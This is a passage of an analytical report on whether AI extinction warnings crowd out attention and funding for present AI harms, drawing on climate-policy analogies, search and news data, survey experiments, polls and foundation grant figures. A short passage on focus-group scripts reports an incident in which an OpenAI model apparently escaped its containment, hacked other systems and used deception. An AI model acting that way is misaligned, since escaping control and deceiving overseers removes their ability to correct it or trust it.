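| Faked media in elections | Make AI output easier to identify | Punish interference, teach voters to check sources, rerun an election in extreme cases |
| Attacks on power grids | Release powerful models in stages | Find and fix weaknesses, keep backup power, rehearse repairs |
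| Loss of control to AI decision-makers | Refrain from building the most dangerous capabilities | Require human oversight, audit decisions, remove harmful systems |

Both columns contain measures against present harms and against catastrophe, so this division differs from the 2023 quarrel, though the two overlap in practice. Bernardi and colleagues observe that much of the effort against the risks of modest AI systems goes into adaptation, while people worried about more advanced systems concentrate on the systems' capabilities. Some of the hostility between the two camps may therefore come from a disagreement about methods.

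The case for more adaptation is that restriction will work less well over time. As training gets cheaper, governments would have to supervise smaller and smaller developers, and eventually perhaps individual citizens. Some developers release models without safeguards, and small teams can cheaply remove the safeguards from other models. Models also leak, as Meta's Llama did a week after the company began giving researchers access. Even when restriction works, it also limits beneficial uses, since removing virology from a model makes it less useful to a scientist fighting a disease as well as to a terrorist.

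Kapoor and colleagues go further and call resilience, society's ability to withstand what AI does, the most neglected defence against AI risks. They want to make it central and treat alignment (getting AI systems to act on people's goals) as only one part of a broad portfolio. They criticise people who rely mainly on slowing AI down, though they accept that a slower pace can provide valuable time. They set these priorities because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. Someone who thought governments could restrict access to the most dangerous models would reasonably put more resources into doing so.

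Gore's old fear applies here almost unchanged. A company could justify releasing powerful AI by arguing that society can cope with it, and may do so even if no one has funded the measures needed to cope. The *Notes* essay warns AI safety advocates against treating adaptation as surrender, and calls the idea that absorbing shocks competes with preventing them "clearly a mistake". The climate evidence supports the essay's view as far as public opinion is concerned, but it does not rule out competition within a fixed budget or the use of adaptation as an excuse for delay.

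The two approaches can also help each other. Bernardi and colleagues recommend that companies release frontier systems in stages to give society time to prepare, much as slower warming gives farmers time to breed new crops. But adaptation has limits for AI too. One remedy they suggest is for government agencies to remove harmful AI decision-makers, which works only while people can still do so.

Planning for AI harms is also harder than planning for climate change. A city can build for a metre of sea-level rise, whereas Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that AI's part in causing harm is often far more indirect and unpredictable. Climate policy is a weaker precedent for spending on adaptation than they suggest. They say that 27% of total climate finance goes to adaptation, but that is the OECD's figure for developing countries, and the worldwide share is about 3%.

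### Whether present harms lead to catastrophe

Some writers think present AI harms could help cause a later catastrophe, whereas a flooded town does not noticeably warm the planet. If those writers are right, work on present harms and work on catastrophic risk complement each other in a way that climate adaptation and mitigation mostly do not.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, describe several ways AI could act as a risk factor. In their sense, a risk factor makes the destruction of humanity more likely or harder to respond to, but need not cause it directly. War between great powers is the usual example. Social media recommendation systems can spread misinformation and deepen political divisions, making it harder for a country to respond to a pandemic or reduce its emissions. Rivalry over AI could raise the risk of nuclear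 war and tempt developers to skimp on safety as they approach human-level AI. Surveillance could help a repressive government stay in power indefinitely.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen offer this as a hypothesis and give no probabilities. Each route is plausible, but several require many steps. For misinformation to worsen a deadly pandemic, it has to reach many people and change what they do, and the outbreak has to be one that a better-informed public would have contained. One of their routes involves crowding out, since governments absorbed in an AI arms race would give less attention to other existential risks.

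In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes a decisive scenario from an accumulative one. In the decisive scenario, a superintelligent system causes the catastrophe abruptly. In the accumulative scenario, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compares the accumulative scenario to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually minor but have a large combined effect.

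She illustrates it with an imagined world in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have ruined public debate, and people no longer trust their governments. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments cannot cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic does show that shocks spread fast, but supply chains and economies largely recovered, so it is poor evidence that a global shock becomes permanent. Her scenario shows that accumulation could end in catastrophe but not that this is likely, and she calls for simulations to test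 the idea.

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, are more cautious about where accumulation leads. They imagine someone who keeps asking a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic and acceptable by itself, but over many conversations the chatbot may make it harder for the user to consider other explanations. Such harms are difficult to notice and measure. They are also difficult to blame on the AI, since a user may turn to a chatbot because he is already isolated.

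Li and colleagues offer a version of the distraction hypothesis when they argue that a focus on vivid catastrophes can lead people to overlook this slow damage. But they make the same criticism of safety tests that examine one answer at a time, and present-harm researchers use such tests too. They say they have identified mechanisms to investigate and have not proved harm.

The main objection to these arguments is that many present harms do not lead to extinction. A family that wrongly loses its benefits because of a faulty algorithm suffers a serious injustice, but it is hard to see how that could lead to the end of civilisation. Kasirzadeh concedes in a footnote that not all social risks have existential implications, and that she chose ones that could have wide effects. Advocates for that family should be wary of using the argument, because if present harms mattered only because they might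 lead to catastrophe, the family's case would be among the lowest priorities.

Even if present harms can lead to catastrophe, that does not mean that working on them is the best way to prevent it. Better labels on synthetic media might reduce the risk of nuclear war by a tiny amount, but the same money might reduce it more if spent on military hotlines. Kasirzadeh thinks the decisive scenario needs central control of advanced AI, somewhat like the rules against spreading nuclear weapons, while the accumulative one needs a network of bodies watching separate sectors. A government that accepted her whole argument would still have to divide its staff between these institutions.

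### What carries over

The lesson about taboos applies best to AI. Anyone who asks the other side to keep quiet should have evidence that its work does damage, which the campaigners against adaptation never had. The lessons about counting also apply. Funding for work on present harms could grow while its share of the total falls, as happened with adaptation, and the measured share will depend on what researchers count.

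The findings about scarce resources apply wherever people must divide a fixed sum. Like the Germans who divided €10, a foundation with a fixed technology budget could shift money towards present harms after a scandal about chatbots and children, even if the scandal made its trustees more worried about AI in general.

The climate comparison is a less certain guide to public support. The *Notes* essay reports that climate campaigners did better once they connected the subject to daily life, and it cites an Anthropic survey in which 64% of people worried about job loss and 27% about AI escaping human control. Concern about jobs could lead people to think about catastrophic AI risk, as local flooding sometimes leads them to think about climate change. But a person who prepares for floods is already thinking about a warmer world, whereas someone worried about losing a job to AI need not be thinking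 about extinction. The essay also notes that disasters such as Hurricane Sandy in 2012 did not bring change in proportion to the problem, so a visible AI disaster might not produce a law even if it alarmed everyone.

Three climate findings do not carry over to AI without new evidence. In economic models, adaptation and mitigation displace each other because they reduce the same damage, but most work on present AI harms does not reduce the same damage as work on catastrophic risk. The strong correlation between support for adaptation and support for mitigation depends on broad agreement that the planet is warming. The experiments on complacency tested how people respond to hearing that a danger is manageable, whereas the critics of 2023 were objecting to people who said that the danger from AI might not be manageable.

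## Public attention after the extinction warnings of 2023

If the warnings of spring 2023 drew public attention away from present harms, people should have shown less interest in those harms afterwards than they would have if ChatGPT had been released without the warnings. Häggström points to an early attempt to check this by Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance and places himself closer to the catastrophic-risk side. In December 2023, Grunewald published an analysis of Google searches and Twitter follows.

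### Searches and followers

The search data begin in January 2022 and cover 14 topics, mostly connected with present harms: four issues, five advocates such as Timnit Gebru and Meredith Whittaker, and five organisations. After the extinction warnings made the news in spring 2023, search interest in 11 of the 14 was higher than in the first months after ChatGPT's release.

ChatGPT could have caused that rise by itself, so Grunewald used a simple causal model to separate the two influences. In equations, it looks like this:

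interest in a topic = a × interest in extinction + b × interest in AI + other causes

interest in extinction = c × interest in AI + other causes

The number a is the effect of interest in extinction on interest in the topic. Estimating it means comparing times when people searched for AI equally often but searched for extinction more or less often. The comparison is fair only if the "other causes" in the two equations are unrelated. Grunewald measured everything in standard deviations, so if a were 0.3, a one-standard-deviation rise in interest in extinction would move a topic from its median level of interest to about its 62nd percentile.

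| Topic | Effect of interest in extinction | 95% interval | Change after extinction became news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to +0.39 | +0.5 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.06 to +0.49 | +0.3 |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | +0.20 to +0.59 | −0.1 |

For the nine topics not in the table, the interval includes zero. Interest in extinction therefore seems to have lowered searches for two topics, raised them for two, and made no detectable difference to the other ten. The small loss for "AI ethics" is more relevant than the result for copyright, because most people who look up copyright are not thinking about AI. Searches for "AI ethics" still rose by a standard deviation, but if the model is right, they would have risen slightly more without the extinction warnings, which would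 be a mild case of crowding out.

Grunewald calls this weak evidence because the model probably leaves out things that affect both kinds of interest. For example, a newspaper story about the extinction statement might quote Bender's objections, and some readers would then look up both. It is also odd that interest in extinction appears to raise searches for Bender by 0.4, but searches for Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who are famous for warning about it, by only 0.1 each.

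On Twitter, advocates who work on present harms gained followers at least as fast during and after the wave of extinction coverage as before it. Whittaker, Bender and Arvind Narayanan had sudden jumps in followers. All three had publicly criticised the warnings, so some of their new followers may have been more interested in that dispute than in present harms. Those followers would still see whatever else the three posted.

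Grunewald saw interest in extinction fall back within the year. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, found that searches for "AI extinction" had stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and later summits. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, then rose when the press reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Trippenbach and his co-authors work for organisations that want to mobilise the public on AI risk, so they had good reason to welcome a surge of interest in extinction. Because so few people looked up the subject, it probably did not displace much else from public attention for long. The rise in searches for regulation suggests that a present harm can make people curious about AI policy in general, including policies that would also reduce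 catastrophic risk.

### What the news covered

News coverage of AI grew sharply before the extinction statement appeared. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected articles from 18 popular English-language news sites for the six months before ChatGPT's release and the six months after. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, and the share that touched on danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. These figures imply that the number of articles touching on danger rose from about 50 a month to about 380.

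Two coders then read 200 danger-related sentences from each period. They judged AI to be the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before the release and about two thirds of those from after it. The share of sentences about vague threats from AI roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one coder's count. But the share about specific dangers such as fraud and abuse also grew, and Ryazanov and colleagues name these dangers first among the reasons for the shift. The share of sentences that were neutral about AI or described it protecting people from something else fell.

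This suggests that total attention was growing, with vague and concrete worries increasing together. However, the data end on 31 May 2023, the day after the extinction statement, so they cover the pause letter and Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google but almost nothing after the statement.

In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) analysed 16,312 English-language news articles from 27 countries, published until October 2024. Each article mentioned at least one negative effect of AI and could mention several.

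| Risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal risks, such as job loss and political manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related risks, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive risks, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, such as sexual deepfakes | 8.3% |
| Existential risks | 7.2% |
| Environmental risks | 1.9% |

Discrimination and bias alone appeared in 13% of the articles that Allaham and colleagues counted, nearly twice the share for existential risk. This seems to conflict with the complaint that journalists are obsessed with extinction. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* mentions one version of that complaint, from the independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented journalism that foregrounds possible extinction. The finding and the complaint can both be right if few articles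 cover extinction but editors display those most prominently, which the study did not measure.

Their counts are rough. Paywalls and missing pages excluded most of the articles they found from the sample. They also used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort the risks, and when they checked about a thousand of its decisions, 15% were plainly wrong. Still, the figures give a rough upper limit on direct displacement. If every article that mentioned existential risk had replaced one about a present harm, coverage of present harms would have lost roughly a fourteenth of its potential volume, at a time when coverage of AI as a whole had multiplied.

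Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of articles, compared with 6.8% for left-leaning outlets. The difference is small, but it should make critics a little less confident about what outlets would have covered instead, since an editor who drops an extinction story may replace it with one about Chinese chips.

### Three experiments with headlines

Experiments can show, on a small scale, what people would have thought without the warnings, which counts of searches and articles cannot. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses before each study, so they could not choose them to fit the results.

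Hoes and Gilardi had some participants read five news headlines, each with the article's opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about AI's immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone between newspapers would not affect the answers.

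Everyone then rated statements about existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. The studies used three kinds of rating:

- capability: how likely AI is to cause the problem or be capable of causing it;
- likelihood: how likely the outcome is within the next ten years;
- impact: how significant the outcome would be if it occurred.

If the distraction hypothesis is right, people who have just read about extinction should rate immediate harms lower than the control group. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and with that many tests some results will look significant by chance. The last column therefore gives p-values adjusted for the number of tests, and the usual threshold for significance is 0.05.

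| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks, capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Existential risks, capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks, capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Immediate harms, capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Immediate harms, capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Immediate harms, capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
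| Immediate harms, likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Immediate harms, likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate harms, impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Immediate harms, impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, so participants were paying attention. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harms were also increases, though only the one from Study 1 was clearly larger than chance would explain. In Study 3, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, regardless of which headlines they had read.

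### The awkward result in Study 2

In Study 2, the extinction headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points out of ten. The adjusted p-value of 0.051 narrowly misses the usual threshold, but the result is still some evidence of an effect. The drop would make sense if losing a job seems less serious to people who have been reading about human extinction. If anything, the same people thought immediate harms were more likely.

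Study 3 did not reproduce the fall. It found an increase of 0.11 points, and the reported p-value implies a 95% interval from about −0.2 to +0.4. A fall as large as Study 2's is well outside that range. The simple average of the two estimates is a fall of about 0.15 points, which would be too small to matter much if it were real.

Differences between the studies might explain their different results. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British, while everyone in Study 3 was American. People in Study 2 rated one statement from each category, while those in Study 3 rated all of them. This meant that the control group in Study 3 also had to consider several ways AI might destroy humanity. Doing so could have made job losses seem smaller to them too, which would have hidden an effect of the headlines. This is speculation, but a study in which the control group rated only immediate harms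 could test it.

The impact scale is also imprecise. Participants in Study 3 rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate harms, but anyone who took human extinction literally should have rated it far higher. They may have been expressing general unease about AI, or discounting outcomes they did not believe in, even though they were asked to suppose that the outcome had occurred.

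### What five headlines can show

In the article, Hoes and Gilardi say only that they found no consistent evidence that extinction narratives distract people, though their title makes a stronger claim. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the result, goes further and treats the distraction claim as untrue. But failing to find an effect doesn't show that there is none. Study 3 can usefully rule out a fall of more than about 0.2 points on its ten-point scales, but only for the effect of five headlines within a few minutes.

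By 2024 most participants had probably heard that AI might end humanity, so the experiments measured the effect of slightly more exposure to a familiar message. The critics, however, were complaining about the message's arrival and its repetition over months. Longer exposure can change beliefs about extinction much more. Among 89 people who attended a Harvard discussion of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in March 2026, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. They had chosen to attend and were already alarmed, and the survey did not cover present harms.

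Participants also came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. Hoes and Gilardi balanced the samples for gender and ideology, but people who regularly take online surveys may know more about AI than most. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants about signing a petition for responsible AI development, but the article reports effects only on the ratings. Stated concern may not predict action well, as with the Norwegian farmers who said they would apply for a subsidy and mostly didn't.

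The article provides less evidence on the reverse worry, that attention to present harms lowers concern about catastrophe. Every study included a group that read only about immediate harms, so the design could test this, but the article reports regression results only for the extinction headlines.

Most of the critics were not predicting how a headline would affect an ordinary reader's view of biased software, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people talk about AI, points out. The review counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether extinction narratives affect institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Hoes made a similar point in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does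 not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

### A small experiment in both directions

An earlier experiment tested for crowding out in both directions. In 2023, Friedrich surveyed 82 students for a course on AI safety. Some answered questions about AI safety before questions about AI bias, and others answered them in the opposite order. If one worry drives out the other, people should express less concern about whichever subject comes second.

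According to the summary in *More evidence x-risk amplifies action against current AI*, thinking about safety first did not lower the perceived importance of bias, support for policies against it, or support for funding research on it. Thinking about bias first did not lower the same three measures for safety either. The only significant effect was that students who considered safety first gave more support to policies against bias (a standardised effect of 0.23). Concern about the two subjects had a modest positive correlation of 0.28. In the abstract of *Are AI safety and AI ethics memetic rivals?*, on the website of the course provider BlueDot Impact, Friedrich concludes that the two are "memetic allies, rather than rivals".

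That is too much to conclude from 82 students. With about forty in each group, an experiment can usually detect only fairly large effects, so this one could have missed a moderate loss of concern. One significant result among six comparisons could also be due to chance. Still, Friedrich's result is in the same direction as the increase in Study 1 of Hoes and Gilardi, and it is the only experimental evidence here on the reverse worry.

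A reader of Friedrich's summary objected that general support for both causes can hide conflict over particular policies. Someone worried about extinction may want only a few companies to build advanced AI, to slow the race between them, while someone worried about present harms may fear the power those companies would gain. Friedrich replied that competition law could deal with the concentration of power. The survey cannot settle this, because it is much easier to agree that AI bias deserves a policy response than to choose between licensing only three companies and keeping the market open.

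### Is there a finite pool of worry?

According to the finite pool of worry hypothesis, people have a limited capacity for worry, so when they become more anxious about one danger they become less anxious about others, even if those have not changed. The psychologist Elke Weber and her colleagues based it partly on surveys of Argentine farmers, whose worry about politics fell as their worry about the climate rose. Agar and Vilaça apply the hypothesis to artificial superintelligence, which they describe as a "charismatic extinction threat". A danger that vivid might make people worry less about duller ones.

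The COVID-19 pandemic was a much tougher test of whether worry is finite than anything in the AI debate, because a frightening new danger reached nearly everyone at once. Evensen and colleagues questioned the same British people before and during the pandemic and found little sign that they had become less worried about climate change. Sisco, Weber and colleagues found that people who worried more about the virus also tended to worry more about the climate. People still worried about climate change as the pandemic took over, but they paid less attention to it.

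The AI experiments measured worry, which seems able to grow. Searches, posts and front pages measure attention, which is scarcer because people have limited time to read each day. Richards and colleagues based their case for diversion on finite attention, so evidence that people still worry about bias does not refute it.

Two worries about AI may also compete less than worries about a virus and the climate do. Someone who reads that AI could escape human control may conclude that the companies building it are reckless, and so trust them less with hiring or children as well. The small increases in concern about immediate harms would fit this explanation. But nobody has tested it directly, for instance by asking participants how much they trust AI companies and checking whether the change in trust accounts for the change in concern.

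### What worries the public

Polls differ on how much more people worry about present harms than catastrophic ones, largely because their questions differ. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a campaign group that Trippenbach and colleagues draw on and partly represent, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. It found that 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. In other polls, about 60% say they are concerned about losing control of AI. So when people can choose any number of concerns, loss of control is about as common a worry as unemployment. But in the Anthropic survey that the *Notes* essay cited, more than twice as many people worried about job loss as about AI escaping human control.

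Americans seem particularly anxious about work and politics. In a 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71% were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 77% that people could use it to stir up political chaos. Two thirds feared that AI companions would replace human relationships. Parents in the five-country survey worried most about romance, with 69% disliking the idea of a child forming a romantic relationship with an AI and 52% disliking the idea of a friendship.

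The public is less preoccupied with AI than these figures alone suggest. In the same five-country survey, people ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. A rise in concern about extinction from AI could therefore take attention from any of those subjects instead of from present AI harms such as discrimination.

Experts do not divide neatly between present harms and catastrophe either. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three risks, out of 24, that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). When researchers were asked for a single main worry in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% named long-term existential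 risk.

### Which warnings move people to act

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. Researchers use this method, called maximum difference scaling, because people who rate messages one at a time tend to give them all high marks.

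Messages about jobs scored highest, followed closely by messages about children, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six. Trippenbach and colleagues, who take the risk of extinction seriously, conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children to create demand for regulation that would also reduce the larger risks.

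The test supports only part of that advice. Because people had to choose between messages, one theme could gain only if another lost, as when Germans were given €10 to divide between two kinds of climate project. The test shows which message people prefer, but not whether the losing message would persuade them if they heard it alone, or whether it would weaken the others. It also doesn't show that messages about catastrophe do badly in general, because weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, particularly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. The wording of a single message could also matter a lot. One about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real lowered the results for the whole mental health theme.

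Jobs were the best theme for Trippenbach and colleagues, but people in their focus groups rarely saw jobs as a political matter, even though they cared deeply about them, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Workers who respond by retraining do not add to demand for safer AI. The campaigners' strategy works only if concern about jobs leads people to support rules on powerful models, and the message test did not measure whether it does.

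A more recent project tried to include that step in a single message. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played scripts about AI to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. According to the firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the most persuasive script began with present problems such as jobs, harm to children and privacy, moved on to catastrophic risks, and ended with proposed regulations.

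The first version defended the part about catastrophic risk by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Between the two rounds, details emerged of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked into other systems and used deception. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with this story, and people who had dismissed catastrophe as fearmongering began to take it seriously. Most had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

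The incident is an example of both kinds of risk, since it had already happened and was a small case of what people worried about losing control had predicted. It may therefore have made catastrophe believable when job losses and executives' warnings could not. But Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time, including an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction, and it published no scores. It also did not report testing a script that started with catastrophe, so we cannot tell how much the order mattered.

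In the first round, participants supported the six proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophic risk. The proposals included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting and an emergency "kill switch", all of which catastrophic-risk campaigners want. For these proposals, at least, worries about present harms were enough to win participants' approval. Conservatives accepted them grudgingly and disliked "more regulation" in general, while some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently.

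## Who funds each kind of AI work

Crowding out is more plausible in grantmaking than in public opinion, because a foundation can spend each dollar only once, while people can become more worried about extinction without becoming less worried about biased software. Even in grantmaking, it happens only when a donor funds work on catastrophic risk with money that would otherwise have gone to work on present harms.

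### Money for catastrophic-risk work

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It began funding AI safety in 2015, when few other donors were interested, and many of its early grants were small. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes a first grant of $250,000 in 2019 to a training programme that some students ran as a side project. The programme now takes around 100 people at a time.

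Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone. Longterm Wiki quotes an outside tally of about $336 million for all of Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants from 2017 to 2024, or 12% of its giving. The tally probably uses a narrower definition of AI safety, since Coefficient Giving's own figure for 2024 is half of that eight-year total.

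Commitments also overstate what grantees can spend in a year. The 2026 figure includes Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Coefficient Giving's staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

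Other donors are also giving more. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people looking for grants, estimates what each gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. The table combines the *Bulletin*'s figures for four of these donors with Coefficient Giving's own.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351m | over $1,000m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m |
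| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m |

The total is about $490 million for 2025 and $1.5 billion for 2026. Many of the smaller funders' figures are guesses. For example, the estimate for Longview, which advises wealthy donors, is double the growth in a running total on its website over the first half of 2026. The *Bulletin* also puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 total at $400 million, about $50 million more than Coefficient Giving's own figure.

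Governments and companies also contribute. The Alignment Project, launched by Britain's AI Security Institute, had more than £27 million by February 2026, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* (2026). It usually gives each project between £50,000 and £1 million. OpenAI's $7.5 million contribution, which it announced in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, is small compared with the private grants above. None of these figures include what AI companies pay their own staff to do safety research.

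### Money for present-harm work

Grunewald listed grants from two major funders of AI ethics groups, the Ford Foundation and the MacArthur Foundation, to three organisations: Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League, AI for the People, and Timnit Gebru's DAIR.

| Recipient | Donor | 2019 to 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | Ford | $0.21m (2019), $0.20m (2020), $0.57m over five years (2021) | $1.33m over three years |
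| Algorithmic Justice League | MacArthur | none listed | $0.50m over two years |
| AI for the People | Ford | $0.30m (2021) | none listed |
| AI for the People | MacArthur | $0.20m over two years (2021) | $0.35m over two years |
| DAIR | Ford | $1.00m over three years (2021) | $1.10m over two years |
| DAIR | MacArthur | $1.00m over two years (2021) | none listed |

The two foundations awarded $3.07 million in 2021 and $3.28 million in 2023. For each recipient, the length of the grants matters more than these totals. The Algorithmic Justice League received about $0.11 million a year from its 2021 grant and about $0.69 million a year from its two 2023 grants. DAIR received $0.83 million a year from its 2021 grants and $0.55 million a year from its 2023 grant, so its support from these two donors may have shrunk once the older grants ran out.

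Ford made both of its 2023 grants in August, less than three months after the extinction statement. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so Ford may have been planning these before the statement appeared. Grunewald concluded only that the worst and most immediate fears about funding looked implausible, and data from three organisations could hardly support a stronger conclusion. That October, Buolamwini said that talk of existential harm shifts money. Her own organisation had just received the largest grant on the list, but she could still have been right about other groups, or hers might have received more without such talk.

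On 1 November 2023, ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, made a larger promise of more than $200 million, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023), for the public-interest priorities of Kamala Harris, then US vice-president. They gave no timetable. Much of the work they described already existed, and the Ford Foundation's *Philanthropies Launch New Initiative to Ensure AI Advances the Public Interest* says it "builds on years of investment", so it is unclear how much of the money was new. One of their aims was to use AI to improve people's lives, which goes beyond preventing harm.

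The foundations announced the funding on the opening day of Britain's AI Safety Summit, which dealt mainly with catastrophic risk. The attention around the summit may have encouraged them to act, in which case work on catastrophic risk brought in money for work on present harms. But the Ford Foundation's president, Darren Walker, credited years of work by organisations that Ford already supported and did not mention extinction.

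In 2025 ten foundations started Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million initiative. Six of them had also joined the $200 million pledge of 2023, so adding the two amounts could count some money twice. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists democracy, education, culture, work and security as its priorities, and includes automated lending decisions under security. The partners make some grants through a common fund and others separately.

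The grants so far are a small part of the money promised. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* reports that in May 2026 the common fund gave $500,000 each to ten organisations, including DAIR and the AI Now Institute. It gave another $3 million to a project, led by the research institute Data & Society, on how communities can influence AI. It also set aside $10 million for an open call, which Humanity AI (2026) launched in September for community-led projects in education, work and the arts. That call does not cover the security priority, so a group fighting discrimination in lending would have to fit its proposal under another heading or look for funding elsewhere.

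MacArthur separately announced $10 million in grants to support the initiative. The grants listed in MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* include $2 million each for AI Now's work on national security, the Brookings Institution, and a forum on AI and social science at the London School of Economics. AI Now and DAIR both criticised the extinction warnings in 2023 and have received new funding since. However, only part of these foundations' spending goes to work on specific harms such as discrimination or fraud.

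Public research grants are harder to add up, because an agency may file a study of biased medical software under medicine, computing or civil rights. The US National Science Foundation, a major government funder of university research, has supported both kinds of work. It started a programme on fairness in AI with Amazon in 2019 and one on safe machine learning with Open Philanthropy in 2023.

### Growing amounts and a falling share

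Foundation money for present harms appears to have risen since 2023, but money for catastrophic risk has risen much faster. If Humanity AI spends its $500 million evenly, at $100 million a year, and all of it goes to present harms, that would be 22% of the combined total with Coefficient Giving's $351 million in 2025, but only 9% once Coefficient Giving reaches $1 billion. The share for present harms can fall without any group working on discrimination losing money, just as adaptation's share of climate finance fell while the amount rose.

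These totals also don't support the reverse worry, that work on present harms takes money from preventing catastrophe. Coefficient Giving's AI commitments roughly tripled in the year after ten large foundations started Humanity AI. They might have grown faster without it, but those foundations had not been among the main funders of catastrophic-risk work.

Present-harm advocates can still fairly say that groups working on catastrophic risk outspend them. The single grant to Resolution is twenty times what Humanity AI's common fund awarded in its first round. The extra money lets an organisation hire more staff, publish more and meet more legislators. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since technical research on large models needs expensive computing and a campaign against a biased welfare algorithm does not. Still, the gap means that present-harm groups could lose influence even while their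 budgets grow.

### Whether the same donors pay for both

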